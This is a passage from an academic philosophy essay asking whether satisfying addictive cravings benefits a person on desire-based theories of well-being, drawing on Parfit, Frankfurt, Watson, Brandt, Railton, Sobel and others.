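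On the composite view, the pleasureless injection is also not good for the woman, but because it is not worthwhile rather than because she doesn't enjoy it. A desire theorist who adopted this view would have to accept that some things are worth wanting and others are not, whatever a person desires. Many people hold a desire theory precisely to avoid that claim.

### Freud's choice

Freud's choice to think in torment rather than be euphoric and confused shows what is wrong with requiring that a person enjoy getting what she wants in order to benefit from it. If Freud did not enjoy thinking, then on this view being able to think did him no good, and he gave up euphoria for only pain. It is much more plausible that thinking clearly was good for him, even though it hurt. The composite view is consistent with this, since thinking is worthwhile and he wanted to do it.

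Hedonic subjectivism may also imply that Freud benefited from getting what he wanted and that Parfit's addict does not, because it requires only a disposition to take pleasure in something. Pain can prevent a person from enjoying what she would otherwise enjoy. If Freud's pain had stopped, he would presumably have taken pleasure in thinking clearly. Parfit's addict is in no pain, and she still feels nothing when she has her injection.

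This answer depends on what Freud would have felt without the pain. Suppose he cared about thinking clearly but would never have taken any pleasure in it. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who never feel pleasure or displeasure but have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others. Pallies takes Chalmers to think that the Vulcans' lives can go well or badly for them, depending on whether they achieve their goals.

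Pallies doubts it. He imagines someone who seems eager to collect rare flowers and smiles when he finds one, but who experiences only sights and sounds, as though he were watching a film. Nothing in his experience amounts to caring about the flowers. Pallies asks what in a Vulcan's experience would amount to caring, since a Vulcan feels no pleasure or displeasure.

The question is harder to raise about a man in Freud's position who takes no pleasure in thinking. He knows what each option would be like, and he judges that thinking clearly is worth the pain. Pallies denies that such a judgment can make something good for a person who isn't disposed to take pleasure in it. But if it can, the judgment would also distinguish this man from Parfit's addict, who wants her injection every morning but would rather not want it.

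## Does it matter that the person does not want the craving?

A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Wanting to lose the craving is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. If she would rather not have the craving, a desire theorist might say that satisfying it does her no good. The theorist could still say that Freud benefited from thinking clearly, since he presumably stood by his desire to do so even though it meant being in pain.

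### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt used second-order desires to explain free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own criticism of it. Frankfurt compares three people whose addictions have the same physical basis and are equally irresistible.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain because he wants to act on it. The craving is literally his, but he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

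The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would try to make it stronger again.

The wanton does not care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan carefully how to get the drug and even have some desire to avoid it, but he never asks himself whether he wants to act on his craving. Frankfurt thinks that all animals with desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults are wantons.

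Frankfurt was writing about freedom and moral responsibility, not well-being. He thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he could not have refrained, and may be morally responsible for taking it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls his actions, but they differ in how far their actions express who they are. A person can freely do something that is bad for him, so the willing addict's freedom does not show that the drug benefits him.

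A desire theorist who wants to apply Frankfurt's distinction to well-being can appeal to Railton's idea that a person's good must not be alien to her. If the unwilling addict experiences his craving as an outside force, satisfying it may seem to benefit him no more than giving in to someone else's demand.

### Counting only the desires a person wants to have

The simplest restriction is that a desire counts toward well-being only if the person wants to have it. A weaker restriction is that a desire does not count if the person wants to be rid of it. Both exclude the unwilling addict's craving, but only the first excludes the desires of the wanton, who neither wants to have his desires nor wants to be rid of them.

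On the strict version, none of the wanton's desires count, so nothing can be good or bad for him. The same is true of a baby or a dog. Even a thoughtful adult would gain nothing from a glass of water on a hot day if she had no opinion about her desire to drink it.

Under the weaker restriction, all the wanton's desires count toward his well-being. If he intensely craves a drug that gives him neither pleasure nor relief, the theory implies that each dose benefits him a great deal. The restriction therefore deals with people who regret their cravings, but leaves the desire theory open to a counterexample about someone who has never thought about his cravings.

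It is also unclear what wanting to have a desire involves. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats people with addictions and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave a drug. He wants the craving but does not want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he cannot. If someone gave him the drug anyway, the strict restriction would count this as satisfying a desire he wants to have, even though he was trying to avoid taking it.

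Frankfurt calls it a "second-order volition" when a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. The doctor has no such volition about his craving, so a restriction that requires one gives a better result in his case. The restriction would need some adjustment, though, because people also want things they can't affect, such as dry weather.

### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis uses second-order desires to explain what values are in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value, on his definition, if and only if people would tend to value it under ideal conditions, which means being as fully acquainted with it in imagination as they can be. Michael Smith, another contributor, explains part of the appeal of such theories. If valuing is a kind of desiring, that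 would explain why people who judge something to be good usually want to pursue it.

Lewis was defining value in general, but a desire theorist could adapt his definition to well-being. Suppose Parfit's addict imagines, as vividly as she can, waking with the craving, having the injection, and feeling nothing. If she still does not want to want the injection, then by Lewis's definition she does not value it, and the theory does not have to count it as good for her.

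The doctor is a problem here too, because he wants to desire the drug. He wants this desire only as a means to helping his patients, so the definition would have to require that people want the desire for its own sake.

### A person in great pain

Parfit considers the weaker restriction as a possible reply to his addiction case, but rejects it because of what it implies about pain. Suppose a woman in great pain very strongly wants not to be in that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, since the state would not be painful if she did not dislike it. If desires she would prefer not to have do not count, then it is not bad for her that this one is frustrated. The restriction therefore implies that being in great pain cannot be bad for her, which is absurd.

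Like the addict, the woman probably wants to be rid of her desire. This counts against the natural reply that she dislikes her state, while the addict dislikes her desire. Suppose the woman could take one of the drugs Parfit mentions, which stop people disliking their sensations but leave the sensations unchanged. She would probably be eager to take it, even though it would remove only her desire to be out of her state and not the sensation itself.

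A better repair is to ask whether the person would still object to the desire if she could always satisfy it. Parfit's addict would, because she regrets her craving even though she has all the drugs she needs. The woman in pain wants to be rid of her desire only because it is frustrated. Most people who are not in pain don't mind wanting to stay that way. If a theory ignored only desires that a person would reject even when they were satisfied, it could imply both that pain is bad for the woman and that the injections do not benefit the addict.

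Another repair is to apply the restriction only to satisfactions. An unwanted desire could then harm a person when frustrated but could not benefit her when satisfied. The woman's pain would be bad for her, and the addict would gain nothing from her injections, although going without them could still make her worse off. This is close to treating every unwanted desire as an aversion in Pallies's sense. The main drawback is that it is hard to explain why a person's disapproval of a desire should cancel the benefit of satisfying it but not the harm of frustrating it.

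Neither repair works for people who disapprove of their own pleasures. Suppose a man loves romance novels but thinks it undignified to want to read them, and would be glad to lose the taste. He would object to this desire even if he could always satisfy it. Both repairs therefore imply that reading the novels is not good for him in itself, no matter how much he enjoys them. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, his enjoyment consists in wanting the experience he is having, so a theory that excludes this desire seems to exclude the enjoyment too.

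### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires. In his addiction case, these are the woman's preference not to become addicted and, once she is addicted, her preference to be cured. Her desire for each morning's injection does not count, on the grounds that she has already taken all those desires into account in forming her preference about the addiction. Counting only global desires also avoids the objection about pain, since a person in great pain would presumably prefer that part of her life to be free of it.

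Heathwood objects that it is unclear which desires are global. Parfit says that a global desire may be about "some part of one's life considered as a whole". But when the woman wants her injection one morning, she is surely thinking of the injection as a whole, not of the needle and the plunger separately. The injection is a part of her life, so her desire for it seems global, and Parfit's theory would have to count it.

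Parfit might reply that only desires about a person's whole life are global. Heathwood points out that this would exclude too much. Parfit recalls elsewhere that as a young man he hoped to become a philosopher. Few hopes matter more to a person than the hope for a certain career, but even this one was not about his whole life. Parfit also could not define a global desire as one that no higher-order desire opposes, because his own objection about pain might then apply to his theory.

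A global theorist could instead count only preferences between complete lives. Parfit's hope would matter because it led him to prefer lives in which he became a philosopher. The woman's craving would matter only if it led her to prefer a life with the addiction to one without it, and it does not. This definition is clearer, but it makes the theory less informative, because the theory can rank two lives without showing how good or bad any particular morning was for the person.

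Heathwood's other objection is that people's global desires may be misguided. Suppose a woman's strict religious upbringing has set her against innocent pleasures. If only global desires count, those pleasures make her life worse. Most people would probably agree with Heathwood that she is better off having them, which suggests that a person's disapproval of a desire is not always a good enough reason to ignore it.

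Global preferences may also be inconsistent. Parfit prefers fifty superb years to an endless life that is barely worth living, and he thinks this supports a global theory. Heathwood asks him to compare the fifty years with a hundred years that are each about 95 percent as good. The longer life seems better, and two hundred years that are each slightly less good seem better still. After 45 such steps, each year is only a tenth as good as at the start, though every step seemed to be an improvement. If Parfit prefers each longer life to the one before it, but also prefers the fifty years to the last life, his preferences are circular. A theory that measures well-being by these preferences then implies that the last life is both better and worse than the first.

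### Can she decide that her life is going well?

Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that the global desire theory is the same as the life satisfaction theory, on which a person's well-being is her own judgment of how well her life is going overall. He thinks she can make that judgment only by comparing how her life is going with how she wants it to go.

This leads Plant to an objection he calls automaximisation. If a person's own judgment determines how well her life is going, she can make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it is. Plant reports that he has decided to judge his own life this way as a precaution, although he does not believe the theory. Parfit's addict could do the same. Under the theory, her life would then be superb, injections included, even if she enjoyed nothing in it more than before.

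However, this objection is weaker against a theory about desires than against one about judgments, because a person may be able to decide to call her life excellent, but she usually cannot make herself want the life she has. If the woman still wants to be cured, calling her life excellent does not satisfy that desire.

Plant's other objection is harder to answer. A dog can feel pain and want it to stop, but it probably has no preferences about its life as a whole. If only global desires count, setting the dog on fire would not reduce its well-being. The same problem arises for babies and for people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from forming such preferences. A theorist could count particular desires for these individuals and global desires for everyone else. But then pain would matter to a person's well-being for one reason when she was a baby and for another when she was an adult.

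### Values in place of second-order desires

In his reply to Frankfurt, Watson argues that a second-order desire has no special authority, because it is only another desire. Suppose a man wants heroin and also wants not to want it. The second-order desire adds another desire to the conflict, but it does not explain why he should side with it. He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins. A third-order desire would have the same problem.

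Frankfurt had anticipated this worry. He thought that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson answers that in that case the commitment matters, not the second-order desire. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. A man deciding whether to enter treatment asks whether treatment is worth trying, not which of his desires he would like to be strongest. If he concludes that it is, he will then want his desire for treatment to be strongest.

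Watson's argument is a particular problem for a summative desire theory. The theory already counts the woman's wish not to be addicted as a frustrated desire with its own intensity. The restriction would also let that wish cancel the value of satisfying the craving. If the wish is only another desire, it is not clear why it should have this extra power.

Watson thinks that people are motivated by their values as well as their desires. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good and fulfilling life. Someone may want a thing without valuing it at all. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

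A person may also value something, but less than the strength of their desire for it suggests. This fits the drinker who enjoys alcohol as much as she did ten years ago but wants it more. If the benefit of a drink depends on how much she values it, the benefit need not increase with her craving. Restricting which desires count would not help in the same way, because she might be content to have the desire, and it would then count at full strength.

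Watson grants that a person may still have a reason to satisfy a desire he does not value, if he will suffer otherwise. But that is a reason to get rid of the desire, and in some cases a tranquilizer or a cold shower would do that just as well. This seems right about someone who takes a drug only to quiet a craving.

Values and appetites are not always opposed. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and that they would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals and they never felt hungry again. He mentions the craving for tobacco as another acquired appetite whose value outsiders find hard to understand. A smoker may value a cigarette after dinner, including the longing that comes before it. A theory based on values can imply that this cigarette is good for her and that one she despises herself for wanting is not.

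### Theories of well-being based on values

Watson, like Frankfurt, was writing about freedom, but other philosophers have since based theories of well-being on values. Valerie Tiberius and Jason Raibley hold, roughly, that a person's life goes well to the extent that she realizes her values. For Tiberius, valuing something involves a fairly stable pattern of desires, emotions and judgments that fit together. If a person regrets her craving for a drug she does not enjoy, the craving would not belong to such a pattern.

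Dale Dorsey's theory, which he calls judgment subjectivism, relies more heavily on beliefs. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) reports that Dorsey thinks people value what they believe is good for them. If Parfit's addict believes that her injections do her no good, she does not value them, however much she craves them.

Bruckner wonders whether Dorsey can avoid circularity. Dorsey wants to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, but he appeals to her beliefs about what is good for her. If a woman is unsure whether a drug is good for her, it does not help to be told that the answer depends on whether she believes it is. Value-based theorists could avoid this problem by saying that valuing something does not require a belief about one's own well-being. A woman may value the survival of a rare bird without thinking that its survival would benefit her. But they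 would then have to explain why realizing her values makes her own life better.

People can also value the wrong things. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no value in satisfying them. He differs from a man who chooses celibacy as the best life for himself but admits that he is giving something up. If well-being depends only on values, the first man loses nothing by going without sex, even if he would have enjoyed it. Watson suggests that the pleasure must count for something, but he then wonders whether an anxious man would feel any, and whether pleasure in something worthless is good.

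Tiberius has a possible answer, because her theory does not rely on judgment alone. The man's rejection of sex may fit too poorly with his desires and with what he enjoys to settle what is good for him. This makes her theory more plausible in his case. But the more a theory lets desires and pleasures correct a person's judgments, the less it can rule out a craving just because the person judges it bad.

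### What does she see in it?

Bruckner proposes a simpler test. A desire contributes to a person's well-being if and only if she could, if asked, explain what she sees in its object well enough for people who do not share the desire to understand. A woman who wants to watch the sunset might say that the colors are gorgeous. If she could say only that she has always watched it out of habit, Bruckner thinks that watching it would not benefit her. Even an unusual desire, such as a man's desire to count blades of grass, passes the test if he can explain that counting them is soothing.

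The test gives plausible results in several cases that troubled the other views. A person in pain can say that it hurts. The woman with the strict upbringing can say what is pleasant about the pleasures she disapproves of. Parfit's addict can say that she wants the injection very much, but not what is good about it. Her craving would fail the test even if she had never thought about whether she wanted to have it. The test therefore also excludes the wanton's craving if he cannot say anything good about his drug.

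Bruckner contrasts his test with Frankfurt's later idea of caring about something wholeheartedly. A person can meet Frankfurt's condition just by never questioning her devotion, whereas Bruckner requires her to be able to give other people reasons. A dog can't give reasons, so applying Bruckner's test to animals would again imply that nothing is good or bad for them.

The test also does not determine how large a benefit is. The drinker who wants alcohol more than she used to can truthfully say that she enjoys it, so her desire passes. If the benefit is proportional to the strength of her desire, the theory still exaggerates how good the drink is for her. The test also has to require that a person's description be true, because someone with an intense craving might invent a reason, such as saying that the drug relaxes him when it doesn't.

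### The willing addict

Frankfurt's willing addict is a problem for any view on which a person's approval is enough to make satisfying a craving good for them. He wants to have his craving and to act on it, and he prefers his life with the addiction. If he also judges that such a life is good, he may value it in Watson's sense. A view that relies on approval therefore implies that the drug benefits him.

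This is not implausible as Frankfurt describes him, because he is delighted with his condition, but his delight may be what makes his life go well. To test whether approval matters by itself, suppose that he takes no pleasure in the drug, in his craving, or in the thought of being addicted, but still approves of having an intense desire and acting on it. If the craving has an intensity of 10 and his approval merely allows it to count, each dose is worth 10 to him. It is hard to see why approval should make such a difference to a dose that does nothing else for him.

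A value-based theorist could say that the benefit depends on how much the person values taking the drug, which may be much less than he craves it. The theory would then imply a small benefit rather than a huge one. Some people will accept that realizing a sincere and considered value is always worth something, even when it brings no pleasure. Anyone who thinks the dose is worthless to him needs a further requirement, such as that he enjoy it or that it be worth wanting.

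The origin of a person's approval may matter too. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth, might approve of the desires they act on. Suppose that Parfit's drug gave the woman a craving and also made her glad to have it. Her global preferences would then favor the addiction. But if the injections did her no good before, it seems strange that they should become good for her because the same drug changed her opinion of them.

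A theorist could count only approval that people form without manipulation. Plant discusses a similar requirement from the philosopher L.W. Sumner, who thinks a person's endorsement of her life must be informed and autonomous. A rule against manipulation would exclude the drugged woman's approval, but not that of a man who started using a drug freely and gradually came to see himself as an addict and to like being one.

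### Approval that comes and goes with the craving

Many people with addictions are willing at some times and unwilling at others. A man may wake up determined never to use cocaine again, decide that evening that one more night of it is worth the consequences, and regret it the next morning. Watson notes that some desires influence a person's evaluations in this way only while he has them. Hunger is different because someone who has just finished a large meal can still think that eating is worthwhile when one is hungry, whereas the man rejects his evening judgment once the craving has passed.

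If the man only has to approve of his craving when he takes the drug, the restriction excludes very little. The craving itself produces the approval that allows it to count, and he is more likely to approve of a stronger craving. The theory would then imply that the dose benefits him, even though he spends most of his life thinking that it does not.

Counting whichever view he holds for longer would give a better result in his case, but it would make a person's well-being depend on something that seems irrelevant. If his cravings became frequent enough to take up most of the day, his evening judgment would be the one that counted. The theory would then imply that the same dose now benefited him because his addiction had worsened.

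A person's later judgment is not always authoritative either. Plant imagines a man who has a happy, hard-partying youth and is very satisfied with it at the time, but becomes puritanical in old age and concludes that those years went badly. He may have become wiser, or his tastes may only have changed. If his later view settled the matter, his early pleasures would have stopped being good for him decades after he had them.

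Watson's definition of values favors what a person thinks in a cool moment, which would exclude the man's evening judgment. This is probably the best answer for his case, but a calm judgment is not always more reliable. Suppose a pregnant woman decides well in advance to give birth without painkillers, then changes her mind during labor. Her first decision was calmer, but she now knows how much labor hurts and may be right to change her mind. The man's craving does not seem to teach him anything comparable about cocaine. It makes him want the drug more, but he knew just as well that morning what taking it is like.

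## Would full information remove the craving?

Knowing enough about a drug might remove a person's craving for it. Full-information theories of well-being offer this hope because they count what a person would want if she vividly grasped all the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton proposed different ways of working out what she would want.

We can apply their proposals to the same person, Nora, who has smoked a drug for years. She once enjoyed it but no longer does. When she sees her pipe, she craves the drug intensely, for its own sake, and the craving continues while she smokes. She knows all this about herself.

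### Foreseeing the consequences

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick begins with Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. An obvious objection is that people often want things they know are bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to make them ill. Sidgwick answers that they foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so expecting to be ill does too little to weaken their desire to drink.

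Sidgwick therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and fully realized them in imagination. He specifies "now" because some conduct changes what people want, so a man might never regret his choice and yet live as a contented pig "when he might have been something better".

Suppose Nora's craving has a strength of 9, and smoking tonight will lead to losses she will mind with a strength of 30. The thought of those losses now moves her with a strength of only 4, so she smokes. If she felt them in advance at full strength, she would not smoke. Sidgwick's definition therefore implies that smoking is bad for her on the whole, which is plausible.

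But if the drug is as harmless as the one in Parfit's addiction case, Nora has no such losses to imagine. Only her wish not to be addicted opposes the craving, and if its strength is 3, the craving is stronger. The definition then implies that smoking is good for her.

Sidgwick says that a result is desirable if a person would desire it when he thought he could attain it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Such a forecast would reveal when something attractive would turn out to be disappointing, so Sidgwick might expect Nora's craving to fade once she fully imagined how flat the experience would be. But her forecast is already accurate, since she expects no enjoyment and gets none.

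In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the pull of a cue is its learned value multiplied by kappa. Suppose that imagining the flat experience halved the learned value of Nora's pipe, from 2 to 1. If sensitization has raised kappa from 1 to 5, the pull would still be 5, compared with 2 before she was sensitized. The exercise might even strengthen her craving, because vividly imagining drug use can trigger a sensitized system.

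Sidgwick remarked that people are sometimes aware, even while yielding to a desire, that the good it leads them to expect is an illusion. He took this to show that people desire only what appears good to them. It also suggests that recognizing the illusion does not always remove the desire.

The result also depends on when Nora does the exercise. In the morning, with no pipe in sight, she might want to stay away from the drug that evening, but by evening she might want to smoke, though she has learned nothing new. Sidgwick's definition refers to what she would want "at the present point of time", so it seems to give two answers about the same dose.

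Parfit later raised a related objection to subjectivist theories, on which a person's reasons, or her good, depend on her own attitudes. He argued that even after informed deliberation a person might have no present desire to avoid future agony, although she clearly has a reason to avoid it. David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, replies that Parfit defines subjectivism too narrowly and that subjectivists can account for this reason. For example, on a theory that counts how much Nora will hate tomorrow's withdrawal, she has a reason to avoid it even though she doesn't care about it tonight.

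### Repeating the facts

Brandt's test resembles a course of treatment, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts her desire with the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt allows only facts and logic. He rules out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced relaxation and the influence of someone's prestige, because any of these might bring in values from outside. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt proposes replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

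Some desires for drugs might well fail the test. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* imagines a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who finds 60 too far away to worry about. If she repeatedly brought that fear vividly to mind, she might lose her desire to smoke.

Nora could also remind herself every day that the drug will give her no pleasure and that she may lose her friends by taking it. But if her craving does not depend on what she believes about the drug, as Holton and Berridge think, it may persist. It would then be rational by Brandt's definition.

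Brandt saw that his definition had results like this. He wrote that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them, and that these "qualify as rational". Sennett thinks accepting this is a serious mistake. The definition also counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger, and of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends. Brandt's defenders could insist that these people do not really appreciate the facts. Sennett answers that this either is speculation without evidence or assumes what they need to prove.

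According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt explained that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts "would actually diminish it". Suppose two people crave the same drug and know the same facts about it, but one is more deeply sensitized. The milder craving fades during cognitive psychotherapy and the stronger one does not. Brandt's definition then has the strange consequence that only the person with the worse addiction has a rational craving.

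Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational desires, which cognitive psychotherapy does not affect. Irrational desires would be those it changes, and rational desires would be those it creates or strengthens. "Non-rational" describes Nora's craving better, but a desire theorist would still have to decide whether non-rational desires count toward well-being. If they do, the craving counts too, while excluding them would also exclude many harmless tastes. For example, a man's love of the smell of rain may stay the same whatever he learns about rain.

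Brandt thought people could use his test to make decisions. In an example that Velleman (1988) discusses in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt advises a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. If Nora asked the same question about smoking tonight, the answer might be yes, but she would still not know whether smoking would do her any good.

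### Asking an adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines that an ordinary person, A, gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about himself and his circumstances, becoming what Railton calls A+. What A+ wants for himself may differ from what is good for A. For example, A+ has no use for further information, while A may badly need it. Railton therefore treats A+ as an adviser and asks what he would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's position. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A has in this sense.

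In Railton's example, Lonnie feels miserable while traveling abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would help. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead of milk.

Nora-Plus would probably want Nora not to want the drug. She knows that Nora will not enjoy it, and she does not have to recommend something just because Nora craves it. The same reasoning applies to the drinker who enjoys alcohol as much as she did ten years ago but wants it more. Her adviser knows this and does not have to rate each drink more highly just because the craving has grown.

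But Nora-Plus may not be free of the craving herself. She is Nora with more knowledge and greater mental powers, and knowledge does not undo sensitization. When she vividly imagines Nora's evening with the pipe, she may start to crave the drug and want Nora to have it. In a passage from *Facts and Values* that Loeb (1995) quotes, Railton requires the adviser to be free of cognitive error and of lapses in instrumental rationality, meaning mistakes in choosing means to her ends. An adviser could meet both requirements and still have a craving.

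Railton concedes in a footnote that A+ may be unable to set his own desires aside completely when he considers what he would want in A's place. He compares the problem to a measurement that disturbs the thing measured, and recommends caution. One could stipulate that Nora-Plus gives her advice only when she is not craving the drug. This seems sensible, but it requires her to be in a certain state of mind as well as fully informed.

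### When going without is agony

Suppose going without the drug would be agonizing for Nora, as it is for Parfit's addict after the first hour, and nothing else would relieve her. Nora-Plus may then want her to smoke after all. If so, Railton's theory implies that smoking is good for her, which may look like the result idealization was supposed to avoid.

The advice seems right, though, because relief from agony is a real benefit. Lonnie doesn't enjoy clear liquids, but Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of what they do for him. To check whether Nora-Plus recommends the drug for a similar reason, suppose that a harmless pill would end the agony just as quickly. Nora-Plus would presumably be at least as happy for Nora to take the pill. And if the craving faded after an hour without causing pain, Nora-Plus would have no evident reason to recommend the drug.

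Railton distinguishes what is a good for someone from what is best for him on balance, but the argument from craving is about what is good in itself. A desire theorist therefore has to ask the adviser, Nora-Plus, a more precise question, such as what she would want Nora to have for its own sake. Nora-Plus might name relief from pain but leave out the drug.

Recommending the drug is not always right, even as advice about what to do. If a week of withdrawal would free Nora from the craving for years, Nora-Plus might want her to go through it. To decide, Nora-Plus has to compare what that week would be like for Nora with what the years after it would be like.

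### Can one adviser know every life?

Some critics doubt that anyone could make such comparisons. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. One of his examples, which he recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is a first kiss. An adviser is supposed to know exactly what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like for her. But after several kisses, the adviser can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

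Addiction makes the problem worse because Nora-Plus would have to have Nora's craving to know from experience what it feels like. If the incentive-sensitization theory is right, this could require a lasting change in her brain. She might then be unable to appreciate a life in which seeing a pipe triggers no craving. If she forgot each life before trying the next, she would have nothing to compare. If she relied on descriptions instead, she might underestimate the craving, as a person who has just eaten may underestimate hunger.

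Connie Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains that a person can choose licorice ice cream over peach without becoming a different kind of person, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" does require such a change, because appreciating each life takes different sensibilities. In Rosati's view, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

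Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel, but if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Nora might have the same complaint about an adviser who has never craved anything.

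In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Nora has an ideal of a sober life, then advice to stop smoking appeals to something she already cares about, even if the craving is stronger at the moment. This reply does not work for Frankfurt's willing addict, who has no such ideal.

According to Norlin, Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, and her arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. A theorist could instead require a person to know only what she can know. Rosati herself mentions "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

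Nora may meet this more modest standard most mornings. But she has the same information in the evening, when she craves the drug, so the theorist still needs a reason to trust her calm morning preference over her evening one.

### Why correct a desire at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out in order to answer. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in improving the watch. Similarly, if Nora's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. If better-informed desires are only a more reliable guide to what is already good for her, her desires do not make it good.

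A desire theorist could answer that counting informed desires gives more plausible results. Enoch grants this, at least for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory also needs an independent reason for the correction. Otherwise the theorist is only adjusting the theory to fit judgments she has already made about well-being.

Railton's theory partly avoids the objection, because he denies that the adviser's wants make anything good for Lonnie. He thinks facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and his tastes, make clear liquids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compares this to radioactive decay, where the laws of physics explain both why an event has a one-in-five chance and why a fully informed person would assign it that probability. But then Lonnie-Plus only indicates what is good for Lonnie, as a well-maintained watch indicates the time without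 determining it. Enoch could still ask why these facts about Lonnie determine his good, if not because they affect what someone wants.

Sobel agrees that idealizing is meant to get certain facts right, but says these are facts about what an option would be like, not how good it is. His example is a test to find a person's favorite flavor of ice cream. The testers might vary the order of the samples and have her cleanse her palate between them, so that the taste of toothpaste did not affect her opinion of the first one. They would not need any prior view about which flavor she ought to prefer.

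According to Sobel, a person who misunderstands the thing she wants in a sense wants it as she falsely imagines it, not as it really is. Her informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, which gives a subjectivist a reason to rely on them.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it does not exclude Nora's craving. She has smoked the drug many times and knows exactly what it is like, and she still craves it. If a desire is genuinely for its object when it persists despite complete and accurate information, then her craving is genuinely for the drug.

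Sobel also writes that informed desires are "responsive to" the true nature of their objects, which suggests a stricter test. Nora's craving might survive the facts without being responsive to them, because she might crave the drug just as much whatever she learned about it. A desire theorist could exclude such desires without judging which things are worth wanting. However, many parents would want to be with their children whatever they learned about them, and it would be absurd to conclude that spending time with their children is not good for these parents.

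Heathwood avoids Enoch's question by counting actual desires. He thinks satisfying ill-informed desires is wrong because of the overall harm it does. Sidgwick turned to informed desires partly to deal with Dead Sea apples, but Heathwood's concurrence requirement already excludes them.

Sobel discusses a similar approach by Donald Hubin, who counts only actual intrinsic desires. If a person is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. Nora expected nothing and still craves the drug while she is smoking it, so she isn't disappointed in this way. Her desire is both actual and informed, so choosing between actual and informed desires does not settle whether satisfying it benefits her.

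### Desires "in harmony with reason"

Sidgwick went on to suggest that a person's ultimate good on the whole is what he would desire if his desires were "in harmony with reason" and only his own existence were considered. Parfit reads this as a rejection of the full-information definition. In his view, Sidgwick thought the phrase was needed to exclude irrational desires that a person might have even if he knew all the facts.

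Parfit discusses two such cases. In the first, which John Rawls originally imagined, a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit supposes that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but still prefers to count. In the second, a person would most like a life in which he secretly causes others as much pain as he can. A theory that counts informed desires may imply that these lives are best for them. A desire theorist could reply that real people would never want such lives if they knew the facts. Parfit thinks this defense is inadequate, because anyone who accepts that such a life would be bad for the person who wants it has already abandoned the theory. The reply is even weaker in Nora's case, because there is evidence that real cravings can persist in people who know what a drug will do for them.

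Sidgwick is milder than Parfit suggests. He calls the full-information definition "intelligible and admissible" and notes that it does not rely on any judgment of value. He prefers to mention reason because common sense treats a person's calm desire for his good on the whole as having authority when another desire conflicts with it. This is a good description of Nora's conflict between wanting to be free of the drug and craving it.

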